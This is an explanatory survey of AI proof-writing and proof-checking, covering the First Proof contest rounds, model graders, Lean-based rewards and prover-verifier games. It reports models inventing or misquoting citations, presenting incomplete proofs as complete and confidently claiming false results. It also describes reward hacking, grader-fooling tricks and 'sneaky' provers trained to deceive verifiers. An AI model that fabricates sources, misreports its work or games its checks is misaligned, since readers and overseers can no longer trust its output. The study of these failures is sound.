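In the First Proof project, mathematicians set research questions whose answers they have proved but not yet published, so no model can have seen the proofs. Many of the questions are lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten questions, gave anyone a week to try them, and left the assessment to an online discussion. The original paper, *First Proof* (2026), warned that the questions were not yet a benchmark.

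According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. OpenAI tried the problems with a model it was still training. It first thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct, then at least six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six. For some problems, OpenAI had people pick the best of a few attempts, which made it hard to tell what the model had done alone. Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

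For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the result. They recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three referees graded each submission without knowing which system had written it.

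Referees chose from four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining objections were stylistic. If a proof had a mathematical gap, referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking themselves whether they would trust another expert to fix it without seeing the correction. They rejected submissions whose strategy was not clearly salvageable. The final decisions were as follows.

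| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Only the two best grades counted as a pass. By that standard, 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, and technical faults spoiled some of Momus's runs. At least five of the 19 rejected submissions included a statement that they were incomplete, a much higher share than in the Open Proof Corpus. In one of them, however, the text after that statement reads as if the solution were complete.

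Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct proofs took a mathematician hours to decipher. One referee rated the UCLA harness's solution to a problem about lattices essentially flawless, but complained that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". On another problem, ProofCouncil claimed that a key fact was in the literature. The referees found that it wasn't, spent a long time trying to prove it, and concluded that it was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. They debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

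The third round, in October 2026, used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. It reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and at least one other system solved the tenth. GPT-6 Astra, the model ProofCouncil mainly relied on, solved seven by itself. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

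This time a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or a proof acknowledged as partial got zero for correctness. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this scoring takes the burden of reading a wrong proof into account. It also warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The systems have clearly improved, but the referees still had to read every response, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores for exposition.

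### Where the wrong proofs fail

The second-round referees repeatedly noticed that the systems covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed the hardest ones. Problem 3 is a good example because its easy part needs only school algebra. In this problem, m coins each land heads with probability p, and they have non-negative weights w₁, …, wₘ that add up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

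Most values of p above 1/3 fail. If p is between 1/2 and 1 and there are two weights of 1/2, the total reaches p only when both coins land heads, which has probability p². This is less than p. If p is between 1/3 and 1/2 and there are three weights of 1/3, at least two heads are needed, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is also less than p. Apart from 1/2 and 1, that leaves only values up to 1/3, which are much harder. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, had an argument for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that extending the result to 1/3 might be as hard as fully solving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

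The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on two lemmas for the hard range. One compares arbitrary weights with equal weights, and the other estimates the probability for equal weights. Each submission attributed its lemmas to published work, but the referees could not find them in the cited sources. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to UCLA's comparison lemma. ChatGPT's version, with a strict inequality relaxed, would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. A reader who trusted the citations would have found the rest of ChatGPT's argument straightforward. An expert would have had another reason for suspicion, because the systems claimed far more than the people who set the problem could prove.

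A misquoted theorem can be harder to spot than an invented one, because the theorem exists and is close to what the proof needs. Problem 5 is to determine whether a randomly fluctuating curve has at most one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution over curves that does not change with time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly found one equilibrium, μ, and then tried to rule out any others. Its "key point" was that from every starting curve, there is no chance of reaching a set of curves that has probability zero under μ. But the result it cited proves this only for almost every starting curve, meaning all except possibly a set that has probability zero under μ.

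Such exceptions may sound negligible, but a second equilibrium could consist entirely of them. Imagine a system with two states, A and B, that never moves:

1. Putting all the probability on A gives an equilibrium μ, under which B has probability zero.
2. A system that starts in A never reaches B. The claim therefore holds for almost every starting state, because the only exception is B.
3. Putting all the probability on B gives a second equilibrium.

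So the "almost every" version can be true even when the equilibrium is not unique, and ChatGPT's argument fails where it replaces "almost every" with "every". The conclusion of Problem 5 is still true, and ProofCouncil gave a correct and novel proof of it. Comparing final answers would therefore not have exposed the mistake. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find the error subtle.

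Other failures were cruder. On Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional rectangles, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. It then deduced the result in a few steps. Momus's attempt at the same problem stated two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling every length multiplies their left sides by 16 and their right sides by 32, so neither can hold for rectangles of every size. On the lattice problem, Momus split the proof into cases, solved an easy one, and then used an unjustified claim to declare the proof complete. On another problem, it made up a definition. On Problem 8, ChatGPT asserted that the most important step followed from standard arguments, but the referees said those arguments were not sufficient.

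### Style as a warning sign

Poor style in human writing often signals poor mathematics, because someone who has not understood an argument usually struggles to explain it. A referee can therefore use the introduction to help decide what to check most carefully. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians behind the UCLA harness, argues that models have made this signal unreliable. A model can write conventional mathematical prose, with numbered lemmas and a bibliography, whether or not the argument works.

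The second round supports him. The referees found ChatGPT's failed solution to Problem 8 generally lucid and readable. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 7 was correct, but one referee thought it the most poorly written of the four and the least like a mathematician's work. A reader judging by style alone would have misjudged both, so good writing from a strong system is little reassurance that a proof is correct. Awkward writing may still be a reasonable warning about a weak system. Momus produced sentences that referees could not parse, and nine of its ten submissions were wrong or incomplete.

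The amount of detail in a model's proof is also misleading. A human author tends to write most about the steps that caused the most trouble. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the models' answers had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail for the difficult ones. A referee who knows this can start with the hardest claim and check what supports it, though recognising the hardest claim takes expertise. Referees may trust a colleague to fill in a missing step, but they have less reason to trust a model to do so. ChatGPT could not have filled the gap in Problem 3 from the papers it cited.

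### Using models as graders

Some models check contest proofs well, so they could take over some of this laborious work from people. Dekoninck and colleagues gave 292 proofs from their corpus to a range of models. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the majority decided. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, though on a different sample. The choice of model matters, however. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were correct.

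An accuracy of about 90% is less reassuring when most proofs are wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If 36 of every 100 proofs are correct, it will accept about 32 of those and about six wrong ones, so about one accepted proof in six is wrong. If only ten of every 100 are correct, it will accept nine correct proofs and nine wrong ones. A human grader with the same accuracy would have the same problem.

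Models are worse at giving partial credit unless they have an official solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues measured the average distance between the model's score and the expert's (the mean absolute error). With both aids, o3 was off by 0.96 points out of 7 and showed almost no bias. With neither, it was off by 1.68 points and scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-R1 scored them 2.58 points too high. Their best grader, ProofGrader, combines the scores from several runs and has an error of 0.926 points. Developers can use such graders to score proofs in training, but ProofGrader needs an official solution and a marking scheme, which a new theorem doesn't have.

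Models also have trouble judging their own proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 judged its own proofs correctly 76.9% of the time. Every other judge did better on those proofs, so they were not simply harder to grade. Still, a model can often recognise the best of its own attempts. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and compared them in pairs to choose the best, the share of problems it solved rose from 26% to 47%. Scoring the proofs one at a time raised it only to 36%.

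Style could mislead a model grader too. Dekoninck and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour text they wrote themselves. The ProofRank ratings also showed that a wrong proof can look easy because it skips the hard part. A grader influenced by readability would therefore favour the kind of proof that First Proof's referees rejected.

There is some evidence that newer models catch serious errors in research-level work. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely claimed that it had resolved a problem and that a known bound was too weak. A Gemini model acting as verifier found fatal flaws in the proof, and a GPT model also rejected it. The third verifier, Claude, returned only a technical error, but the software recorded this as a rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous.

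*SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of flaws in proofs from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described 13 others as correct. The model gave a flawed proof a worse rating than a correct one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The ratings are useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but they are far from accurate enough to replace a referee.

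The harnesses in First Proof's second round tried to check their citations, but the referees still found many bad ones. The errors that a model's check misses are likely to be harder than average for people to find. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten second-round problems, including the one about four-dimensional rectangles that no original entrant had solved. But model verifiers decided nine of those passes, and the tenth was for a partial result. First Proof had also published its own solutions in June. Until referees have read the Ansatz proofs, its score can't be compared with those in the table above.

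Graders may also apply different standards. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs graders of First Proof solutions to treat a gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, even when the missing derivation is difficult. First Proof's own referees asked for major revisions to ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10, which had a coherent strategy but did not establish its central lemmas. A grader following the more lenient instructions in *One-Sided Verification* could reasonably have passed it.

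Nobody has collected nearly enough expert verdicts to establish how well models grade research proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a benchmark for model graders from the second-round referee reports, but it contains only 16 proofs. Three of these are correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right 13 times out of 16.

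## Graded prose and the Lean checker as training signals

Developers use graders and checkers during training as well as afterwards, and a mistake there can change what a model learns to write. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, give the formula

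Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε),

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts score 1 and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is about +1.7 for the two that passed and −0.6 for the rest. An attempt that passed by mistake gets the same +1.7 as a correct one. If all eight attempts fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

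### A match with a known answer

The easiest way to score an attempt is to have a program extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. This takes almost no computation and needs no reader, and most open reasoning models were trained this way. But it works only for problems that have a final answer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks only for a proof that the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed a given number d once the odd number n is large enough.

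These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one because it is written differently from the key, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. For proofs, the worse problem is that the programs don't check the working, so a lucky guess gets full marks.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a clear case where the program checks only the last part of a response, so a shortcut that gets that part right receives the same reward as a correct solution. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs. These models also judge proofs poorly, often marking them valid despite obvious flaws.

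### A grade for a written proof

A grader can score any written proof, whether or not the problem has a final answer, but grading a proof takes much more work than checking an answer. Experts are too slow to grade the huge number of attempts that training needs, and a model grader has to reason through each proof. The model being trained can also raise its score with anything that impresses the grader, including things unrelated to mathematics.

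DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how developers can make such a reward work. It has a generator that writes proofs, a verifier that grades them, and a meta-verifier that checks the verifier's criticisms. Shao and colleagues trained the verifier as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems, most of which explicitly asked for a proof.
2. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds.
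3. Mathematicians graded a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
4. The verifier wrote a list of problems with each proof and then a score s′. If the experts' score was s, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has a loophole, because the verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the criticisms too, and trained the meta-verifier on those grades. The verifier's full reward became

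R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, R_score is the reward from step 4, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a made-up criticism earns nothing even if the score is right. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier measured that improvement itself, though, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier likes.

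The generator had a related problem. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made the self-assessment part of its reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z).

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verification finds its reasons sound. If the reasons get full marks, the rewards are:

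| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that gives its failed proof a low score therefore gets a higher reward than one that gives it a high score. But the table uses only the verifier's score for the proof, so the formula encourages accurate self-grading only for flaws that the verifier can find. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that gives itself 0 because of the flaw gets 0.76, while one that gives itself 1 can get 1.

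As the generator improved, the verifier needed harder examples, which took longer to grade by hand. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. However, a proof with a flaw that the models always miss would be labelled 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept that flaw.

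For the hardest contest problems, the finished system starts by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times. It rewrites the best proofs to address the criticisms, and repeats this up to 16 times or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that, at least on contest problems, the generator learned more than how to get high scores from its verifier.

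### The arithmetic of false acceptance

A wrong proof that a grader or checker passes is a false acceptance. Take the earlier example of a grader that passes 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 attempts are right, it passes 180 right proofs and 80 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted proofs are right. If only ten attempts are right, the figure drops to about 8%. In general, if a share p of attempts are right and the grader passes a share a of right proofs and b of wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

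pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

On hard problems p is small, so nearly everything depends on b.

Repeated checks can reduce b. If a proof has to pass three independent checks by this grader, 73% of correct proofs pass but only 0.1% of wrong ones do. Even if only 1% of attempts are correct, about 88% of the accepted proofs are correct. But the checks have to make different mistakes, because a wrong proof whose flaw the grader always overlooks will pass every check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much independent evidence as two. DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks all come from one model, so they are probably worth far fewer than 64 independent ones.

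Random false acceptances do surprisingly little harm to training. In the example, a wrong proof scores 0.1 on average and a right one 0.9, so training still favours right proofs, however few of the accepted proofs are right. Gupta and Joshi show that grading errors multiply the training signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. Here J is 0.8. In one experiment on problems with known answers, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Other models were less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

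The grader's mistakes are dangerous if they follow a pattern, because the model can then learn the pattern. Suppose the 80 wrong proofs that passed all use one trick, such as attributing the hardest step to a paper that does not contain it, and the grader always misses this trick but catches every other error. In a crude model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by its chance of passing, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

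| Rounds of training | Right proofs | Wrong, with the trick | Other wrong proofs | Pass rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 93% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0% | 95% |
| 20 | 23% | 77% | 0% | 98% |

After the first round, the pass rate keeps rising while the share of correct proofs falls. The trick always passes, while a correct proof has a 10% chance of being rejected, so the trick gradually displaces correct proofs. A developer who saw only the pass rate would think training was going well.

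Real training is messier, but similar failures occur there too. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the scoring program wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a model grader overrated phrases that sound like the start of an argument, 94% of the responses became the words "Thought Process:". In a subtler case, the grader scored individual steps of reasoning, and rephrasing the trained model's responses removed 43% of the improvement in their scores. This suggests that the model had partly learned a style that the grader scored highly.

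A test on a fixed set of proofs can miss this. One grader that Gupta and Joshi discuss rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% when it graded a stronger model. Ma and colleagues tested their ProofGrader by having it choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail model grader and 4.62 for choices based on the experts' scores. This is encouraging, but training gives a model far more chances to find a grader's weaknesses than 16 attempts do. DeepSeek's retraining of the verifier on new proofs seems sensible, although it can correct only mistakes that a person or program detects.

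### Acceptance by Lean

Barring bugs and loopholes in the checking software, Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof. Even if only one attempt in a million is right, an accepted proof almost certainly proves its formal statement. The remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the intended theorem.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, found such mistakes while running a model on a public collection of formalized conjectures. The collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces, was missing a hypothesis, and the model wrote a short proof that the statement was false. This error was easy to recognize because nobody would believe that the real theorem was false. But if a mistake made an obscure conjecture easy to prove, the proof would look like a success.

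Unfaithful formal statements cause a problem similar to that of a weak grader. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 formal statements are faithful to the intended theorems and 400 are not. If a model can prove 1% of the faithful statements, and 10% of the others because the mistakes made them easier, Lean will accept six proofs of intended theorems and 40 proofs of other statements. All 46 proofs are valid, but only 13% prove what the user wanted.

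#### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned mostly from Lean's feedback on its proof attempts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail. Its neural network reads the available facts and remaining goals in a Lean proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, discards the ones that cause errors, and spends most of its time on the promising branches. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the proof needs all of them, so the search tends to work on the part that looks hardest.

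AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts, so parts that need three and five tactics give −5 rather than −8. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified.

Lean can only score attempts at formal statements, and people had written far too few of those. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about one million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Human experts judged 60% of the translations correct in a test on 50 Olympiad problems. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. Wrong translations were still useful for training because AlphaProof could practice on a statement even if it didn't match the original problem. AlphaProof was told at random to prove or disprove each statement, so false ones also gave it practice.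 Experts wrote the formal statements for the 2024 Olympiad by hand because those had to match the original questions.

Translating the statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips), and the main training took another 80,000. Checking a proof takes little compute by comparison, so supplying the statements accounted for a large part of the compute needed to produce the reward. Coverage is also limited. AlphaProof skipped the Olympiad's geometry problem because Mathlib lacked what it needed, and a separate system solved it.

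A very hard problem may give no reward at all, because every attempt fails. AlphaProof therefore trains on variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. For a claim about all integers, a variant might cover only primes. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of these variants for one problem, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them together with the original. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this training per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems it tried, including one that only five human contestants solved, after training for two to three days on each of the three.

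#### Later Lean provers

ByteDance trained the system in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) to work lemma by lemma, because it judged that consulting Lean after every tactic was too frequent and submitting only a finished proof was too infrequent. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the system had solved 581 of the 672 Putnam problems in the benchmark PutnamBench by January 2026, using up to ten days of computing on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, had solved 47.

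The h1 system of Moalla and colleagues uses an ordinary reasoning model instead of a specially trained prover. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean returns the errors and remaining goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof uses no placeholders or added assumptions. If the program rejects the proof, a model summarizes what the attempt has established and the work continues. Successful attempts went through up to 1,123 of these summaries, ran for up to 95 hours, and produced up to 7,124 lines of proof.

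With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 Putnam problems in one attempt each and the other two after more attempts, at an average cost of about $18 per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems that reported solving all 672 by the end of September, so this benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best provers. h1 uses Lean for feedback while working on a problem, not as a training reward, although OpenAI may also have used Lean in training GPT-5.5.

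### Finding a proof and formalizing it

In 2025, models could often find an argument that they could not express in Lean. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FATE* with 100 algebra problems from honours and graduate courses (FATE-H) and 100 at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam (FATE-X). They asked each model for a Lean proof. Four models whose reasoning was visible first worked out a proof in ordinary language, and experts graded one of these written proofs per problem. Each model had 64 attempts at the Lean code and needed only one to succeed.

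| Model | FATE-H, prose | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-X, prose | FATE-X, Lean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The models had 64 attempts in Lean and one in prose, so the gap is larger than the table shows. For comparison, doctoral students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems.

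The errors also suggest that the obstacle was translating proofs into Lean. DeepSeek-R1 produced 71 correct natural-language proofs on FATE-H, and all the Lean versions failed. In 70 of them it cited Mathlib theorems that do not exist or misused ones that do, and 70 contained mistakes in the Lean language itself. But none departed from the mathematics of the natural-language proof.

DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model. The other three specialize in Lean and scored lower in prose, possibly because training on the Lean checker's results makes a model worse at ordinary reasoning. Jiang and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which started from the same base model, and found that R1 was better at finding and fixing flaws in its own arguments. They say the specialized training may be responsible, but they did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways.

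The Lean results are now out of date. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues reported that h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol had proved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems in Lean. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, h1 proved 43. The best published result for a specialized prover was 34, by Leanstral 1.5. V4 Flash with h1 did better in Lean than R1 had done in prose a year earlier.

Better models are part of the reason, and access to tools is another. Jiang and colleagues required a complete proof without any feedback from Lean, while h1 lets a model test its code and look up theorems. In one comparison, removing the tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of code reduced h1's FATE-X score from 63 to 49. These tools address the kind of error that R1 made in nearly every proof. Finding an argument and formalizing it are still different skills, but a good model can now learn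 much of how to formalize by trial and error. Moalla and colleagues did not grade the same models' written proofs, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

### What the scores leave out

A high score from DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier does not mean that a proof is easy to follow. The generator is told to write an "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow" solution, but the scoring rules cover only whether the steps are correct, complete and clearly shown. They also require a proof of any result taken from a paper, which should discourage the false citations that First Proof's referees repeatedly found. These rules favour checkable proofs, but they do not reward the generator for explaining its plan, saying where an idea came from or being brief, so a proof that opens with twelve unexplained lemmas can get full marks. The verifier might reject a proof that it cannot follow at all,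 but a model may follow a badly organized argument much more easily than a person can.

AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs instead, because it subtracts one point for every tactic. The five-tactic Lean proof about even numbers would score −5, and the one-line version, which doesn't show the idea, would score −1. The search also merges tactics that lead to the same state, and keeps the one that is shorter and faster to run. The simplest Lean reward, which depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, would not penalize length.

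Developers who want readable proofs therefore have to score readability separately. Lean cannot do this, so even a model that writes only formal proofs would need a human or automated grader for this part of its reward, and the model might learn to fool that grader.

### Using prose to guide a Lean proof

Several systems write an argument in ordinary language first and use it to plan the Lean proof. Hilbert, which had solved 462 Putnam problems by January 2026, uses a general reasoning model for the written argument and a specialized model for the Lean code. *Seed-Prover 1.5* includes a model that turns a written proof into an outline of the Lean proof. Its developers trained that model with scores from a rubric, so the system combines a graded reward with Lean's pass-or-fail checks.

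Written proofs seem to help when the model writing the Lean code is relatively weak. Without its written-proof component, Numina, a system built on Claude Opus 4.5, solved four of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam. The full system solved all 12, but it also used two other models and a special procedure for the hardest problem, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the written proofs. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 solved seven with Opus 4.5 alone and all 12 with GPT-5.2 alone.

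They made a similar comparison with Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas and can start from a written proof. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash and written proofs, Goedel-Architect solved 597 of the 672 Putnam problems with up to four attempts per problem. With the same model and no written proofs, h1 solved 598 with one longer attempt per problem, at a lower estimated cost. Elaborate systems still occasionally do better. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines proof sketches, model graders and AlphaProof, solved an open problem posed by Paul Erdős on which h1 failed 16 times.

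Prose may still be necessary despite these results. The FATE models worked out an argument in ordinary language without being told to, and newer models probably do the same in their hidden reasoning. The planning may have moved from the surrounding software into the model.

A reader would benefit from having the model's prose plan next to the Lean code, but Lean checks only the code. If Lean rejects a step and the model repairs it with a different argument, the plan may no longer match the proof. Someone would still have to rewrite the explanation and compare it with the final code.

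## Training models to write proofs that weaker readers can check

To reward readability in training, a developer needs a reader that is faster and cheaper than a person. A small model is one candidate, because if it can tell a stronger model's right solutions from its wrong ones, perhaps a person can too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), building on a game that other researchers proposed in 2021.

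The problems were school arithmetic, which is very far from research proofs. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age.

### Rewarding only the answer

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to the same problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

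To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave 75 contractors equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors made about 16,000 judgements. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

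### The prover–verifier game

The game adds a second model, the verifier, which uses about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the solution-writing model, the prover. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes solutions. A solution counts as right if its final answer matches the answer key.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards the helpful role for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.
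4. The new solutions join the training data for the next verifier, and both models start again from their original state.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the whole batch of solutions, this one included, that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. A solution with an average or lower score gets −1, whatever its answer. The others get:

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
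|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful | +V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky | −V′ | +V′ |

In the first round, a sneaky solution gave Shawna's age correctly as 9 but then gave 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, a sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. That mistake is easier to miss because the arithmetic is correct.

The game can go wrong if the two roles develop different styles, because the verifier can then recognize wrong solutions by style without checking the arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to guess which role wrote a solution. By the last round, it did little better than chance. With another reward, which gave a fixed penalty whenever the answer did not fit the role, the roles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

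As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were right. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the result.

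### The legibility tax

Training the helpful prover to be legible produced only half the accuracy gain of training a model on answers alone. This shortfall is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on answers alone.

Some of the accuracy lost by training for readability may be avoidable. The prover in this experiment had no separate place to work, so the verifier judged the same text that the prover used to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn the first model's working into a readable solution. They also worried that training a model to make its working look good could teach it to hide its intentions there.

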